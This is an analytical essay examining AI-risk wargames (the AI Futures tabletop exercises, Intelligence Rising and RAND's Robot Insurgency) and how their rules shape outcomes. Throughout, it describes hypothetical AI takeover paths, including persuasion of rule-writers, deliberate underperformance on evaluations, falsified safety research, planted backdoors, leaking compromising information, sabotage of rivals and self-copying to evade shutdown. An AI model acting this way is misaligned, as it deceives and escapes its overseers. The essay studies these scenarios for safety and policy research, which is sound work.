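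The ministry in the invented budget case could test its AI more directly by asking it to write a manual for the economists who would replace it. An AI that wants approval should write a good one, and any resistance would come from managers worried about their deadlines. A plotting AI would have a reason to leave out something important, though it might write an excellent manual if it suspected a test. Either way, the ministry would need an economist able to judge the manual.

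## Ask who plays the AI and who judges its moves: the AI Futures exercises

After a tabletop exercise, the person who played the AI can explain its plan. It is harder to judge why the plan worked, because that depended partly on how well a person could pursue the AI's goals in an afternoon and partly on somebody else's rulings about whether the moves succeeded. Players of the AI Futures Project's exercise have described games that ended in very different ways.

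### How a game runs

Players try to act as their characters realistically would. A dozen people took part in the game that Adler, an AI researcher, described in June 2025. Adler played the AI, others played the US President and his Chief of Staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, has roles for the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and a leading AI company's managers and safety team. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* offered players in Munich more specific roles, including Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and the New York Times.

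In Montréal, a full session lasts three or four hours, and each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months of the story. Parzival allowed ten minutes for each month. Across the two versions, the President has 10 to 30 minutes to deal with a month of crises. The AI's player gets no extra time, even though the AI in the story may think dozens of times faster than a human.

The facilitator, whom the Montréal organisers call "Reality", also plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. In Adler's game, the facilitator came from the AI 2027 team, and AI abilities grew at the pace AI 2027 forecasts. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training stronger AIs. Players can disagree with the forecast and still take part, but the game doesn't test whether progress would be that fast.

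Dice determined that Adler's AI would put its own survival first, which reflects the AI 2027 team's view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The possible goals include aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. In one game the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. In another, it followed its developer's rules but also chased short-term rewards.

The project's original version of the game, which Parzival quotes, starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this date because it was the last point in the scenario that felt close to a robust prediction. It also thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had automated the work of a research engineer. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts its game in January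 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. Players who think better security would have prevented the theft, or that Congress would have acted earlier, can't try either idea in the original game.

Outsiders know less about the detailed rules. In the comments on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's advertisement for a software developer, one volunteer asked for a fuller description of the exercise because AI 2027's summary contained very little about the mechanics. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually play the online version, with language models in the other roles and no need for a human facilitator. Software could make rulings more consistent, but its designers would still have to decide what the AI can do.

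### A person playing a superintelligence

If Adler is right that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his, a human playing the AI will sometimes lose a game that a real one would have won. Players may also overlook whole strategies.

One reader of AI 2027 shared Max Harms's doubt that Agent-4 would accept its shutdown in the slowdown ending. The reader argued that it could instead plant a backdoor in OpenBrain's network, let a competitor steal it, or leak damaging information about committee members who favour caution. A member of the AI 2027 team called this the best objection the team had received, but said none of this had happened in the team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The project's later scenario about competing AIs includes such a theft, so the earlier games were poor evidence that an AI wouldn't try it.

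A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's proposal for a larger game about AI, suggested letting an online audience play the AI together. A crowd could come up with more plans than one person and work on several at once. But it would have more trouble keeping secrets, and a misaligned AI in these games often depends on secrecy.

The players also need to agree on what the AI is. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a test of The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, in which a team of three played "The AI". Some testers weren't sure whether the team represented an independent superintelligence or people misusing AI models whose safeguards they had broken. If that team had taken over the government, the players might have disagreed about whether it was an agentic takeover or a human coup.

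### Two worried governments

One player took part in two versions of the AI Futures game with opposite outcomes. The first resembled Plan A, the project's proposal for an internationally agreed delay. In it, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

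In the second version, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent player. It considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

The player said this was because China had much less bargaining power. The United States had more compute and influence abroad. If talks failed, it could carry on and probably win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover. In the Plan A game, China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China could lead on safety and put everything into closing the compute gap, but it had nothing to offer an American government and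 company that didn't care about takeover risk.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why their attitude mattered. Suppose American leaders value winning the race at 100, sharing the future with China after a pause at 60, and an AI takeover at zero. If they think racing carries a 10% risk of takeover, racing is worth 90 to them and they refuse to pause. They accept a pause only if they put the risk above 40%. Chinese diplomacy can change their decision only by changing one of these numbers, for example by offering a larger share or convincing the Americans that the danger is real.

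Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. He agreed that its position was difficult but wanted to try again to see whether China could win by pushing for a deal early. China would have to act quickly, because the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence. With turns of one to three months, it gets three to nine moves. The late start may have contributed to China's defeat, since an earlier one would give it more time to find allies or make its own chips.

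The AI's goals may also have contributed, since its player draws them for each game. In "Optimal China", the AI sought power but observed some ethical constraints. The American companies' safety tests missed it because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic situations for testing them are hard to build.

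This AI also wanted, to some extent, to follow OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. It put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. The company's staff still had some power over the AI, even though the AI was on its way to winning.

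Missile strikes later destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. As an invented example, suppose the world's stock of AI chips equals 40 months of Taiwanese production, so each month adds 2.5%. If strikes destroy three-quarters of the stock, each month adds 10% to what is left, and whoever controls the factories can catch up four times faster.

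A reader of the player's account objected that the game probably had too few AIs. Future AIs might get most of their goals from their instructions, so copies of the same model could have thousands or millions of different goals. Another participant replied that the game had included many AI factions but had distributed compute very unevenly. One company's AIs, which worked from much the same instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the compute, money and access to powerful people, so he thought it reasonable to treat the world as having one to four important AIs and many minor ones.

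That approximation works as long as compute stays concentrated. If millions of customers could each run a strong AI under their own instructions, some of those AIs might warn people about the others. The public had access to the most advanced AIs in one phase of the game. Those AIs didn't change the outcome, but the player thought they might have if there had been a pause.

### Takeover by advice

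The player who compared the two games came away thinking that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone who matters strategically needs an AI adviser, and the AIs can then use any conflict between people to advance their own goals. This is a combined path, because each official chooses to use the adviser.

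Persuasion can also make an obedient AI dangerous. Suppose an AI has misaligned values but follows its written rules, accepts correction, and advises the people who write the rules. If it gradually persuades them to revise the rules to match its values, it achieves its goals without ever disobeying. The player concluded that developers should perhaps train AIs to avoid undue influence over their users as well as to accept correction, but doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

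That doubt is hard to settle in a game, because the person playing the AI is probably no more persuasive than the person playing the President. If the President's player isn't convinced, the facilitator can accept that or rule that a better persuader would have succeeded.

Small differences in these rulings compound when an AI needs several people's support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it must win over the President, the head of the leading company and the top general, and that each decides independently. If the facilitator gives the AI a 50% chance with each of them, it wins over all three in about 13% of games. An 80% chance with each raises that to about 51%. Someone who saw only the endings might conclude that the players in the 80% games were much less careful, even if both groups had played the same way.

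A discussion of an AI wargame in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* lists the arrival of superhuman persuasiveness among the assumptions that strongly affect play. It also includes a suggestion to settle such assumptions by rolling dice. If facilitators did this and recorded the results, readers could compare games with strongly and weakly persuasive AIs, and discount those whose AIs were much more persuasive than the real systems researchers have measured.

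### AIs that refuse to help

In one AI Futures game, the AIs were all misaligned and declined to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences it would produce. Agent-4 in AI 2027 takes the opposite view and designs Agent-5 in about two months. The players imagined the same kind of AI that AI 2027 describes, but they made a different guess about how hard it is for an AI to give its successor the right goals.

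People who discussed this game disagreed about how far the result would carry over to real AIs. One argued that misaligned AIs would face the same pressure to race as companies do, because an AI that refused to build its successor might expect a competitor's AI to build one anyway. Training might also favour AIs that believed their own alignment methods would work, since that belief would help them do their research. Another replied that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would become surer about it and might coordinate more easily.

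A third commenter thought the AIs would refuse only if alignment was close to impossible. If the problem was just beyond human ability, a slightly more intelligent AI could solve it and then build its successor safely. A facilitator who wants to allow for this has to decide how hard alignment is in that game, which could determine whether a superintelligence ever appears.

In another game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, its player announced that it was deliberately underperforming. Its own side was horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

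This makes the evidence against Agent-4 in AI 2027 harder to interpret. Researchers in that scenario treat signs of sabotage as a reason to suspect hostile goals, but the Western officials in this game would have been wrong to draw that inference. The officials still had good reason to worry, because an AI that decides for itself how much to help has already taken that decision away from them.

An AI in a third game went further and refused to help make AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge. It wanted humanity to flourish, as its developer's rules required, but it didn't trust the company's leaders after the Trump administration took over the company. In the meantime, it was willing to sabotage China's progress. The person who described this game thought it was unrealistic, partly because the AI had started with an optimistic mixture of values.

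The AI used its position to gain a say nobody had meant to give it in who ran the company. By the usual definition, this was an attempted agentic takeover, though a friendly one. A facilitator who counts only hostile AIs as winners would record the game as a success for humanity.

### Deciding that the AI has won

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a game in Washington based on AI 2027, with well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials among the players. The AI openly went rogue, and governments cooperated to unplug the servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost.

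They based this on their prediction that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and rebuild its power by hacking, by manipulating people, or in some way they couldn't foresee. Someone who agrees with Timothy B. Lee that robots are decades away from replacing people might expect the AI to struggle, because it had lost the data centres and would have to rent or steal computing power from people who now knew it existed. In a tally of ten games that included this one, counting it as a human victory instead of a defeat would lower the takeover rate by ten percentage points.

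The players may also have made their position worse by shutting down every AI that could have competed with the rogue one. According to the post, handing the defence to other AIs might have worked, but it would have given power to more systems that nobody fully understood. A different facilitator could have continued for another two turns and made the AI's player show how it would recover.

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. They played four rounds in three hours, in a scenario that began in January 2029. Employees of a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and at first the strike worked. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built artificial general intelligence. This immediately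 made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

With a slower timetable, the strike might have lasted long enough to win a permanent agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that workers will lose their bargaining power in roughly this way. But the game is not independent evidence for this prediction, because the organisers decided when the workers stopped being necessary.

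Sentient Futures' list of roles for the Warsaw game includes governments, companies, funders and the media, but no AI. No player had the job of gaining power for an AI, so it isn't surprising that the game ended with the United States and China close to a world war rather than with an AI takeover. Sentient Futures found the same escalation in all its runs. It warned that the game was only as good as the players' understanding of their characters and was not a prediction.

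The choice of countries can also make war more likely. The Endgame had only two, the United States and China, because earlier players of the European Union had found little to do. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests that having just two states may presuppose a conflict between them, and favors a small group of powers whose alliances can change. The Endgame also set no explicit limit on what a player could attempt in one turn, so players had to guess what the person running it would allow. The piece proposes giving each side limited resources, such as money, compute and skilled staff, and keeping the AI's real abilities secret from the other players.

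Limits would mean fewer quick decisions for the facilitator. A commenter on the same proposal had played both The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and an AI Futures game, which took more than six hours. He felt he had learned about as much from each. In both, he wished he could trust the game to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but the person in charge had time only for quick judgements.

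### What a takeover rate depends on

The AI Futures Project describes how its games end but gives no counts. In the description Parzival quotes, most games finish with superintelligence, governments sometimes leave power to the leading company, cyberattacks always happen, and somebody occasionally invades Taiwan. The description doesn't include the number of takeovers or the proportion of games in which the AI started with misaligned goals. When people began sharing stories from the games online, one of them asked whether anybody was collecting them.

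A takeover rate would mean little without the proportion of games in which the AI is misaligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs take over in 80% of the games in which they are misaligned and in none of the others. If the dice make the AI misaligned in 60% of games, AIs take over in 48% of all games. If the organisers change the dice so that it is misaligned in only 30%, the rate falls to 24%, even though the players are no better at stopping a misaligned AI.

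The table adds a second invented group of players, who lose to a misaligned AI only 40% of the time.

| Share of games in which the AI is misaligned | Takeovers if it wins 80% of those games | Takeovers if it wins 40% of those games |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 30% | 24% | 12% |

Two of these combinations give a takeover rate of 24%, one in which misaligned AIs are rare but usually win and another in which they are common but usually lose. The rate alone doesn't show whether to worry more about how companies train AI or about how governments respond when training goes wrong.

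The assumption that other AIs never take over is also doubtful, given the AI that refused to work until it approved of the company's leaders. If aligned AIs gained power this way in 10% of their games, and the organisers counted those games as takeovers, the 48% would rise to 52% and the 24% to 31%. The second figure rises more because it covers more games with aligned AIs. An AI with mixed goals, such as one that seeks power within ethical limits, complicates the count further because it could be classed as either aligned or misaligned.

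Organisers could solve much of this by publishing the result of each goal roll with the game's ending and reporting separate takeover rates for aligned, misaligned and mixed AIs. They would also need to separate out games in which the American government favours a pause, because that role may have decided the Plan A game before the AI's player had much to do. Even a complete record would not independently confirm AI 2027, since the AI Futures Project used wargames to write the scenario and built later games around its timetable.

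## Ask what the rules allow AI to be: Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has no player for the AI, unlike the AI Futures exercises, where that player can lie, bargain and wait. Its teams represent governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI, and people make every decision until a team deploys it. The designers have learned a lot from the game about how companies and governments might race, but they could learn much less about how an AI might gain power inside an institution, because the rules hardly allow an AI to try.

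### How a game works

In 2017, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge took part in a three-person AI role-play in Oxford that did not end well, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. He and his colleagues began developing their own game in 2018. At first, players chose their roles and could attempt anything, so the results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked, as Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox acknowledged in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). Workshops in 2019 and 2020 produced fixed rules, and an online version followed.

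Two teams usually play the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each round covers two years. A team has hard power for military action, soft power for influencing people, cyber power for hacking and defence, and a budget. It also has AI talent, which stands for researchers, data and compute.

In each round a team takes two actions, and it can keep one of them secret. An action can be almost anything, such as passing a law, bribing a scientist or blockading a port. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, each team must also assign all its talent to research or new products. The teams choose without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then resolves all their choices at once. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success.

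In the 2019 version, teams rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. If one success is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time, and one with four units succeeds about 80% of the time. Teams therefore had a good reason to poach each other's researchers.

Research moves a team along a four-level chart of technologies. Each advance lets the team develop products and capabilities that make it richer or more powerful. At the fourth level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

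A team wins if it builds transformative AI safely, or if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if anyone builds it without enough safety measures, or if the global stability score falls to zero.

### An AI that acts only at the end

For most of the game, AI is something that teams own. A team that develops automated propaganda, for example, gains a point of soft power. AI can also cause harms, which the rules call "concerns". If the teams don't deal with them, global stability falls.

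The rules do include an AI with goals of its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a team at the fourth level can build either artificial general intelligence or Comprehensive AI Services. The game defines the first as an "agentic goal-driven system". The second is the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many AI services that do separate tasks. But the goal-driven system arrives when the game is nearly over. The facilitator rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, then tells the players how the story ends. If the roll fails, the facilitator narrates the whole takeover in that closing speech.

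This rules out an ending in which an AI has spent years making itself indispensable to a government. If the American team used an action to put Alphabet's AI in charge of collecting taxes, the facilitator could allow it and increase the country's budget. The government would then depend on the AI, so institutional embedding is possible. But the AI couldn't slant its advice to the Treasury or ask for a bigger role, because nobody decides what it wants. A combined path could begin only if the facilitator invented one.

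If the facilitator did, the players would be unlikely to notice. No team represents auditors, civil servants, courts or journalists. The designers tried other roles in the early games and found that people with neither advanced AI nor the authority to regulate it could do little to change the outcome. That may be true of a race between companies, but in AI 2027 a whistleblower and a newspaper expose Agent-4, and no team in this game represents either.

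The simplification suits the designers' main purpose of teaching people about the choices they may face before such an AI exists. But it assumes that AI doesn't influence those choices, whereas Agent-3 in AI 2027 already does.

### Companies that promise safety and race anyway

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The company teams spent a good deal of time telling governments, including each other's, that AI safety mattered, but they put most of their talent into more powerful AI. As they approached the fourth level, they either ignored safety until the last moment and then rushed to develop the missing safety technologies, or tried to get governments to pay for those technologies.

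In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy transformative AI a chance to delay. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many of the players already knew about the risks of AI. In some other games, players paused earlier, before anyone had reached the fourth level. The facilitators thought these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but that such caution was perhaps less realistic.

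Some of the racing comes from the rules. A team that delays gives its rivals another round in which to win or attack, and a player whose reckless gamble fails loses only a game. Teams also can't leave their researchers idle, though they can assign them to safety. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually reacted late. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to transformative AI.

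An experiment with much simpler rules found similar behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between SAFE and UNSAFE development in a race against an opponent. In one sample round, the player who chose UNSAFE advanced 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 points, while the player who chose SAFE advanced one step and earned 0.6. Being behind made participants more likely to choose UNSAFE. A computer ran the race, so no facilitator could have influenced them. But this experiment also rewarded speed, so it is evidence of how people respond to such rewards and can't show that real companies face them.

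These results make the 6–4 vote in AI 2027 easier to believe, because players of Intelligence Rising took similar risks to stay ahead of a rival and didn't need an AI to persuade them.

### What states and companies offer each other

American company teams bargain hard with their government. They grow so rich that their spare cash rivals what the government can spend on AI, and they often want something in return for cooperating, such as lighter regulation. Autonomous weapons often cause tension. In quite a few games, a company agreed to build them in exchange for government resources, often in secret, while others refused.

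Late in the game, the American government often tries to take over a company or form a partnership with it. In many of these partnerships, the government provides military protection but the company still decides when to deploy transformative AI. The government very rarely uses the Defense Production Act, which the President relies on in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the companies avoid this because they have so much money and influence by then. If that is right, the President in the slowdown ending would have had to act earlier or against much stronger resistance.

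By contrast, the players for China and for Tencent or Baidu often sit at the same table and plan their moves together without being told to. China can also nationalise its companies more easily, and the facilitators believe this is a large part of why it coordinates the development of safe AI more successfully.

But the facilitators' rulings help produce this difference. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitators can require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent a lawsuit. These are reasonable guesses about American politics, but the games can't show whether nationalisation would be harder in the United States, because the facilitators assumed that it would.

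Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators wondered whether this was good judgement or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. If players find it hard to imagine a company that powerful, they may also overlook a government that slowly comes to depend on the company's AI.

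### Several winners, and treaties that fail

More than one team often reaches transformative AI in the last round, which can happen when a team publishes a breakthrough or has one stolen by hackers. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and if any of them fails, the story ends badly for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each team has an 80% chance of building a safe system. The chance of a good ending is then 80% if one team deploys, 64% if two do, and about 51% if three do. A race can therefore be dangerous even if every company is fairly careful.

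The team in second place may also attack. In quite a few games, China and Tencent, or the United States and an American company, used hacking or military force to stop the leader from finishing, because they feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on them. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly to compete for compute. A few games included nuclear weapons. Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

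Teams struggle to agree on treaties and can easily break them. When they agree to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator can ask each team privately whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have worked on ways to check on each other. Even so, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheats.

Avin and colleagues found in 2019 that cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome, and that it was easier if it started early or the players recognised a common threat. After later games, the facilitators also thought that China and the United States would need to guarantee each other's independence before either built transformative AI, because otherwise whichever country was behind would have a reason to attack. Neither kind of agreement makes the AI safe, so the facilitator still has to roll dice to decide whether it is.

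### How the facilitators reached their findings

The findings come from the memories of Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had run all 43 games between them. They had filled in a form after 17 of the games and written reports for clients after about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any, gave each of them a summary of his own forms. Each then listed his answers to three questions, including which storylines and strategies kept recurring. Saeri then led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups.

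This method can show that a pattern came up repeatedly and that the people who watched it happen agreed on what it looked like, but it can't reliably show how often it happened. Most of the results use words such as "often" or "usually", and people remember a dramatic betrayal more easily than an uneventful round. The claim that no team ever delayed deployment is easier to trust than most, since a facilitator would probably remember an exception, but 26 of the games had no form to check it against.

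Gruetzemacher and colleagues note several limitations. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped to write the study, so they may have steered the stories. They are similar in age, gender and academic background, and they regularly compared notes, so their observations are not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, many of them already interested in AI risk. Small start-ups were responsible for much of the most innovative AI, but the game included them only as outside shocks.

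The players' backgrounds matter most for the findings about China, because the people playing Chinese leaders were mostly Western. The facilitators found that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the US, and became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if a treaty protected Western countries. But they doubted that confident players were necessarily accurate, and noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

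In 2023 the designers added a "Policy Tree" to the game, based on research about how to govern the most advanced AI. The study left out all the games that used it, so its finding that governments lack imagination may not apply to the newer version, which gives players more ideas to start from. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* described teams that could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek, which partly answers the objection about start-ups. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The players still represented only governments and companies.

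### The same decisions with an AI at the table

An invented game, based on patterns the facilitators observed, can show how much depends on who plays the AI. In the second round, Alphabet builds autonomous weapons for the American government in return for lighter regulation. In the third, the United States and China sign a treaty to slow down, but Alphabet secretly continues, using its existing AI to help with safety research and defend its network. In the fifth, China discovers the project and prepares to attack. Alphabet deploys at once, and the safety roll succeeds.

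Under the normal rules, Alphabet has won. Now suppose that a fifth team has played Alphabet's AI since the second round, and that the AI wants power for itself. The other four teams don't know this and make the same decisions.

| Decision | Under the normal rules | If the AI has its own player |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet builds weapons for the government | The United States gains hard power | The AI gets a military role without asking for one |
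| Alphabet secretly breaks the treaty | Alphabet gets ahead but risks exposure | Few outsiders can check what the AI is doing |
| The AI helps with safety research | The final safety roll is more likely to succeed | The AI can falsify results, so Alphabet overestimates its chances |
| The AI defends Alphabet's network | China finds it harder to steal research | The AI can let China find out about the project |
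| Alphabet deploys before China attacks | A successful roll ends the game | The AI passes its tests, and the game continues |

The AI's player hasn't had to persuade anyone. The company wanted the contract, the secrecy and the early launch for its own reasons. Its rivalry with China gave the AI most of what it needed, so this is a combined path even though the AI may not be persuasive.

The facilitator would have to change the final roll, because a public result would tell everyone whether the AI was safe. The facilitator could instead decide the AI's goals secretly at the start and show players only the results of their own tests. The game would also need at least two more rounds after deployment, in which the American government might put the AI in charge of more weapons, or discover the false research and try to take back the weapons the AI already controlled.

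A hostile AI would also change the meaning of China's attack. Under the normal rules, a team that bombs the leader's data centres is reacting badly to losing and makes a catastrophe more likely. If those data centres held a hostile AI, the attack might be the last chance to stop it. It might also start a war in which American commanders let the AI use its weapons freely, and the Chinese players wouldn't know which outcome to expect.

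An AI player could also make cooperation easier. If the teams caught the AI falsifying its research, they would face the kind of common threat that helped players cooperate in the 2019 games. The best time to catch it would be the third round, when the treaty is new and the AI controls little besides the weapons. The American team could use an action to audit Alphabet, but players rarely prioritized audits in the 43 games.

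## Ask what the script settles beforehand: RAND's crisis games

A game of Intelligence Rising ends soon after an AI with goals of its own appears, but RAND's Infinite Potential games can begin after people have lost control of one. Players have two hours to recommend a response and can't change how the crisis began or how it gets worse.

### Two hours and two turns

The games follow RAND's older "Day After" method, in which people face a sudden crisis and work out what to do next. Ten to 16 players take part without preparation. In many games they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss options drafted by their imaginary staff while notetakers keep a record. In the second turn the expert returns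 with later news, which is usually worse, and the facilitator asks the players how well their first response holds up.

Nobody rolls dice or decides whether a recommendation would have worked, so a game has no winner. RAND's analysts use the notes to list the questions the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished for, and the plans they wished someone had already written.

Smith and colleagues open with a crisis because they think the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most or all tasks, are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents instead. Gruetzemacher (2026), one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, points out that researchers have worked extensively on prevention but very little on what to do once an AI is operating outside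 human control. Both are good reasons to rehearse an emergency, but a game that starts this late doesn't test whether governments could still prevent one by controlling where AI is installed.

### The Robot Insurgency game

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and services have failed across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't tell who is responsible. The players discuss whether to threaten a suspected state with force, and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

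A week later in the story, the expert confirms that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through infrastructure worldwide and begun acting on their own, for instance by taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and 17 were current or former US officials, seven of whom had held the most senior posts. Eleven of the 12 players in the third group were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were officials. An analyst may not know what an agency can already do, so a complaint raised by all four groups deserves more trust than one raised by a single group.

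Every group argued about who was to blame, because the best response to one suspect would ruin the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for that help.

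Players suggested some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. But they found it hard to limit themselves to these steps, because not knowing whether another attack was coming pushed them towards more aggressive action.

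No group faces the consequences of a wrong guess. A group that wanted to mobilise against China doesn't spend the second turn fighting a war it started a week earlier. The agents might benefit from fear of China, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027, but the expert's announcement ends the suspicion before it can help them much.

A week may be a reasonable guess for how long the truth would take to emerge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI, as the agents' developer, could search its own records, but officials dealing with 26 deaths and agents of unknown origin might have to wait longer.

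### Why nobody could aim the shutdown

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, but players were unsure which machines those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use across the country, and to reach the companies, including foreign ones, that had built and sold them. To decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't estimate how much harm the shutdown would do.

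A test for infection would be of limited help. Suppose a region has 1,000 control systems for water and power, and agents have infected 50 of them. A test that catches 90% of infected systems and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would lead officials to switch off 140 systems, 95 of them clean, and leave five infected ones running, from which the agents could spread again. Switching off all 1,000 would reduce that risk but leave the region without water or electricity.

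People depend on the machines the agents occupy, so the agents don't need an army to protect them, at least at first. Similarly, the ministry in the invented budget case couldn't spare its system for a month. But the ministry gave its AI more authority, whereas the agents in Robot Insurgency broke into machines that people had given work to. If the agents have goals, this is an agentic takeover that exploits institutional embedding. It isn't a combined path, because nobody gave these agents a role.

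Some players wanted shutdown switches built physically into machines, since agents could disable a software switch. Two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems this would raise, and whether so many manufacturers would cooperate. A compulsory kill switch for advanced AI now has support from both American parties and parts of the industry, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished. Experts quoted there doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Many models are already free to download, and no single company could recall them.

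An AI that runs in many places is especially hard to stop. Vox explained that it could copy itself to every server it had access to, and people might then have to take down large parts of the internet to get rid of it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined that option and two others: specialised AI tools, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Vermeer, who also worked on Robot Insurgency, complained to Vox that people propose wild measures as if they were viable. Players in the game also brainstormed about pulse weapons, which would probably wreck many of the hospitals, pumps and telephones that officials were trying to save.

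A shutdown also requires coordination. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the second turn, so officials might not be able to reach the companies, allies and local authorities they needed. All four groups wanted backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care. At least some players in every group thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. That gave them a reason to keep computing power available, while others wanted to isolate data centres.

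### What RAND decided in advance

The players argued freely, but RAND had settled several large questions before the game began. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from how the game works.

| What RAND fixed | What the players couldn't find out |
|---|---|
| Vehicles, factories and utilities already rely on machines that an intruder can control | Whether their owners would have kept manual controls |
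| People have already lost control of the agents | Whether anyone would have noticed the warning signs and acted on them |
| The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their motives | Whether people could bargain with the agents, or the agents could persuade people |
| Briefings come from human experts and turn out to be right | Whether officials could tell that an AI was misleading them |
| Politics and institutions are otherwise much as they were in 2025 | Whether officials who relied on AI for advice would respond differently |

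The agents' silence makes this game very different from the AI Futures exercises, in which an AI can win by advising people. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology and a way to communicate with them. If communication had been possible, the agents could have offered a truce, blamed China or promised to restore the water supply in return for being left alone, and the committee would have had to decide whether to believe them.

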